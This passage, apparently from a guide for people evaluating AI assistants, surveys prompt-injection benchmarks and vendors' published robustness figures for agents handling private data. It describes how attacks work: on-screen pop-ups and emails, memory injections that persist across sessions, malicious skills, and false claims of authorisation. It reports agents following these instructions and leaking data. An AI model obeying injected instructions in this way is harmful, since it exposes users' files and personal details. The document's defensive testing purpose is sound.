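VPI-Bench (June 2025) has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email service. In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and a pop-up, message or email on the screen contains an attacker's instruction. In about three quarters of the cases, the attacker tries to steal private data, and sometimes also to do other damage, such as deleting a file.

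Cao and colleagues tested two older Claude models with full access to a computer and six models that could use only a browser. On individual platforms, attacks succeeded in up to 51% of cases against the models with full access and up to 100% against the browser-only models. The two groups were tested on different cases, so the gap does not measure how much safer one type of agent is. A standing instruction to watch out for prompt injection made no significant difference overall.

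The two Claude models show why step 9 is necessary. The newer of them was more vulnerable on three platforms and less vulnerable on two:

| Platform | Attacks that succeeded on Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Attacks that succeeded on Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| BBC News | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% |

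The results of testing an assistant with the older model on shopping sites would have been badly misleading after the update. Newer models have generally been more resistant since then, but a tester can't assume that a particular update helps on every platform. After a minor update, 60 runs without a leak would at least rule out a leak rate above about 5%, but a new model needs the full test.

The choice of ordinary tasks also affects the result. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. A test of only summaries could therefore make an assistant look much safer than it is for someone who lets it reply to messages. A test of the birthday errand has to include sending something, because the assistant will have to do so in real use.

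Alizadeh and colleagues, also in June 2025, extended the AgentDojo tasks. Their banking assistant processed fictional balances, addresses and passwords while it worked, and they counted an attack as successful if any sensitive item leaked. Across 16 tasks, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time for most models and 40% for Llama 4. On a larger set of 48 tasks, the average success rate was about 15%.

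Some defences reduced the attack success rate to zero on the 16 tasks, but none of AgentDojo's built-in defences prevented every leak on the 48 tasks. A defence that stops every leak in a small suite can still fail in a larger one. Attacks also lowered most of the models' success rates on the user's own task by 15 to 50 percentage points, so task success is worth recording in the attack runs as well as in the baseline.

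Two suites from 2026 fill some of the gaps. *VisualLeakBench* puts eight types of invented personal details, including phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth, into images of app screens, chats, documents, forms and dashboards. It then checks whether an agent copies these details into its tool requests. This is a good test for derived data, because the private information goes in as a picture and comes out as text. In terms of the table of measures, a copied detail is closer to an attempted transfer than to a completed one, since the tool may not send the data anywhere else.

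*MemHarmBench* (2026) examines prompt injections that last from one session to the next. One part uses Claude Code with the model Haiku 5.5 and static pictures of web pages on subjects such as shopping and travel. The outcome labelled "Adopt" occurred in 6 of 240 cases with clean images, in 96 with images that contained an injection, and in 102 with the same words as ordinary text. Images carried the attack almost as effectively as text. Some test cases should therefore run over two sessions without a memory reset between them. The second session can be a harmless errand, and the tester checks whether anything from the first affects it.

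| Suite | Private data at stake | Role of images | Theft of photos, recordings or address books |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, by Cao and colleagues | Files on the computer and in Google Drive | Carry the attack | None among its listed tasks |
| The banking tests by Alizadeh and colleagues | Balances, addresses, passwords and similar text | None | None |
| *VisualLeakBench* | Eight types of personal detail | Contain the private data | No photos or recordings as such; phone numbers and email addresses, but no whole address book |
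| *MemHarmBench*, image tests | None; they test the agent's later choices | Carry the attack | None |
| AgentTell, by Shahriar and colleagues | Facts about the user and their accounts | Screenshots help the agent read pages | None |

The MobiBound study comes closer to testing for this kind of theft, since its planted data included photos, audio files and contacts, but it tested deceptive apps rather than messages from strangers. AgentCIBench and PriMobiBench measure oversharing and what screenshots reveal.

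If a suite's attacks only ask for a bank document, the decoy photos probably won't leak, even from an assistant that would have sent them on request, so their not leaking is weak evidence that photos are safe. The bank document is a better indicator because a photo in the same folder could probably leak the same way, so the pass rule counts the suite's own files. Rewriting the attack to ask for photos would test this more directly, but that would be a new attack, which is a job for the vendor or a professional security team.

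### Automated testing

Professional teams can search for weaknesses automatically instead of working through a fixed list. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that records which tools an agent uses in each run, such as its file reader or web browser, and uses that record to choose the next test. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4.1, the system was 33% more effective at finding vulnerabilities than a method that ignored this record.

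VeriGrey also tested the personal agent OpenClaw. Starting from ten malicious skills, it found working variants of all ten when OpenClaw used the model Kimi K2.5, and of nine when it used Claude Opus 4.6. An assistant that passes a fixed set of tests may therefore fail against modified versions of the same attacks. VeriGrey covered only attacks within a single session, so it would have missed any that are stored in the agent's memory and take effect later.

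VeriGrey is meant for developers and others responsible for an agent's security, and it produces working attacks, so it is unsuitable for testing at home. A buyer can still ask whether the vendor does this kind of testing and how often. The answer is especially useful for closed commercial apps, because outsiders may be unable to run any test suite on them and may have to rely on the developer's published figures about attacks.

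### Developers' own figures

Published figures for resistance to prompt injection range from perfect to alarmingly low, sometimes for the same model. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's report. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result for Claude Opus 5 and the results after 15 attempts from a test by the security company Gray Swan. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes by an outsider, gives the results after 100 attempts from a test that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran on 14 models.

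| Model | Conditions | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
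| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Unknown | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan's test with the UK institute | 100 | 4.8% |
| Most vulnerable Gemini model | Gray Swan's test with the UK institute | 100 | 75.6% |

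The first row makes Opus 4.6 look safer than the third does, though both are accurate. Only rows with the same conditions can be safely compared. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the same test with the same number of attempts, so that improvement is real. The rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 4.8% for Mythos Preview don't show that Opus 5 is more than twice as resistant, because the attackers had 15 attempts in one case and 100 in the other. The notes also give conflicting rates for Mythos Preview after a single attempt, 0.1% and 0.6%.

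Zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is an impressive result, but as with a home test, the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 2.3%. Anthropic obtained the result in its own software, and another company's browser assistant may use the same model without the same protections.

More recent reports are encouraging but less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the report. Anthropic tested agents without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the products may do better. The review of the 5.1 models also found that resistance to indirect prompt injection had improved, but that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 was accepting claims of authorisation it couldn't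 verify. This matters for private data because an attacker can claim to have the user's permission.

None of these figures covers the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and a user shouldn't assume that an older model's result carries over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2. Anyone reading such a section, from any developer, can look for five details:

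- whether the model was writing code, using a browser or operating a whole computer;
- how many attempts each attacker had;
- whether attackers could change their approach after a failure;
- whether the safeguards of the finished product were switched on;
- what counted as success, since following an instruction to change a setting is different from sending out a file.

The figures in the table cover successful prompt injections in general, and none is specific to photos, recordings or contacts. They also depend on which tools the developer connected for the test. A user who adds a photo connector and three skills from the web may have a setup the developer never tested, so even a 0% result doesn't replace the baseline runs with decoys.
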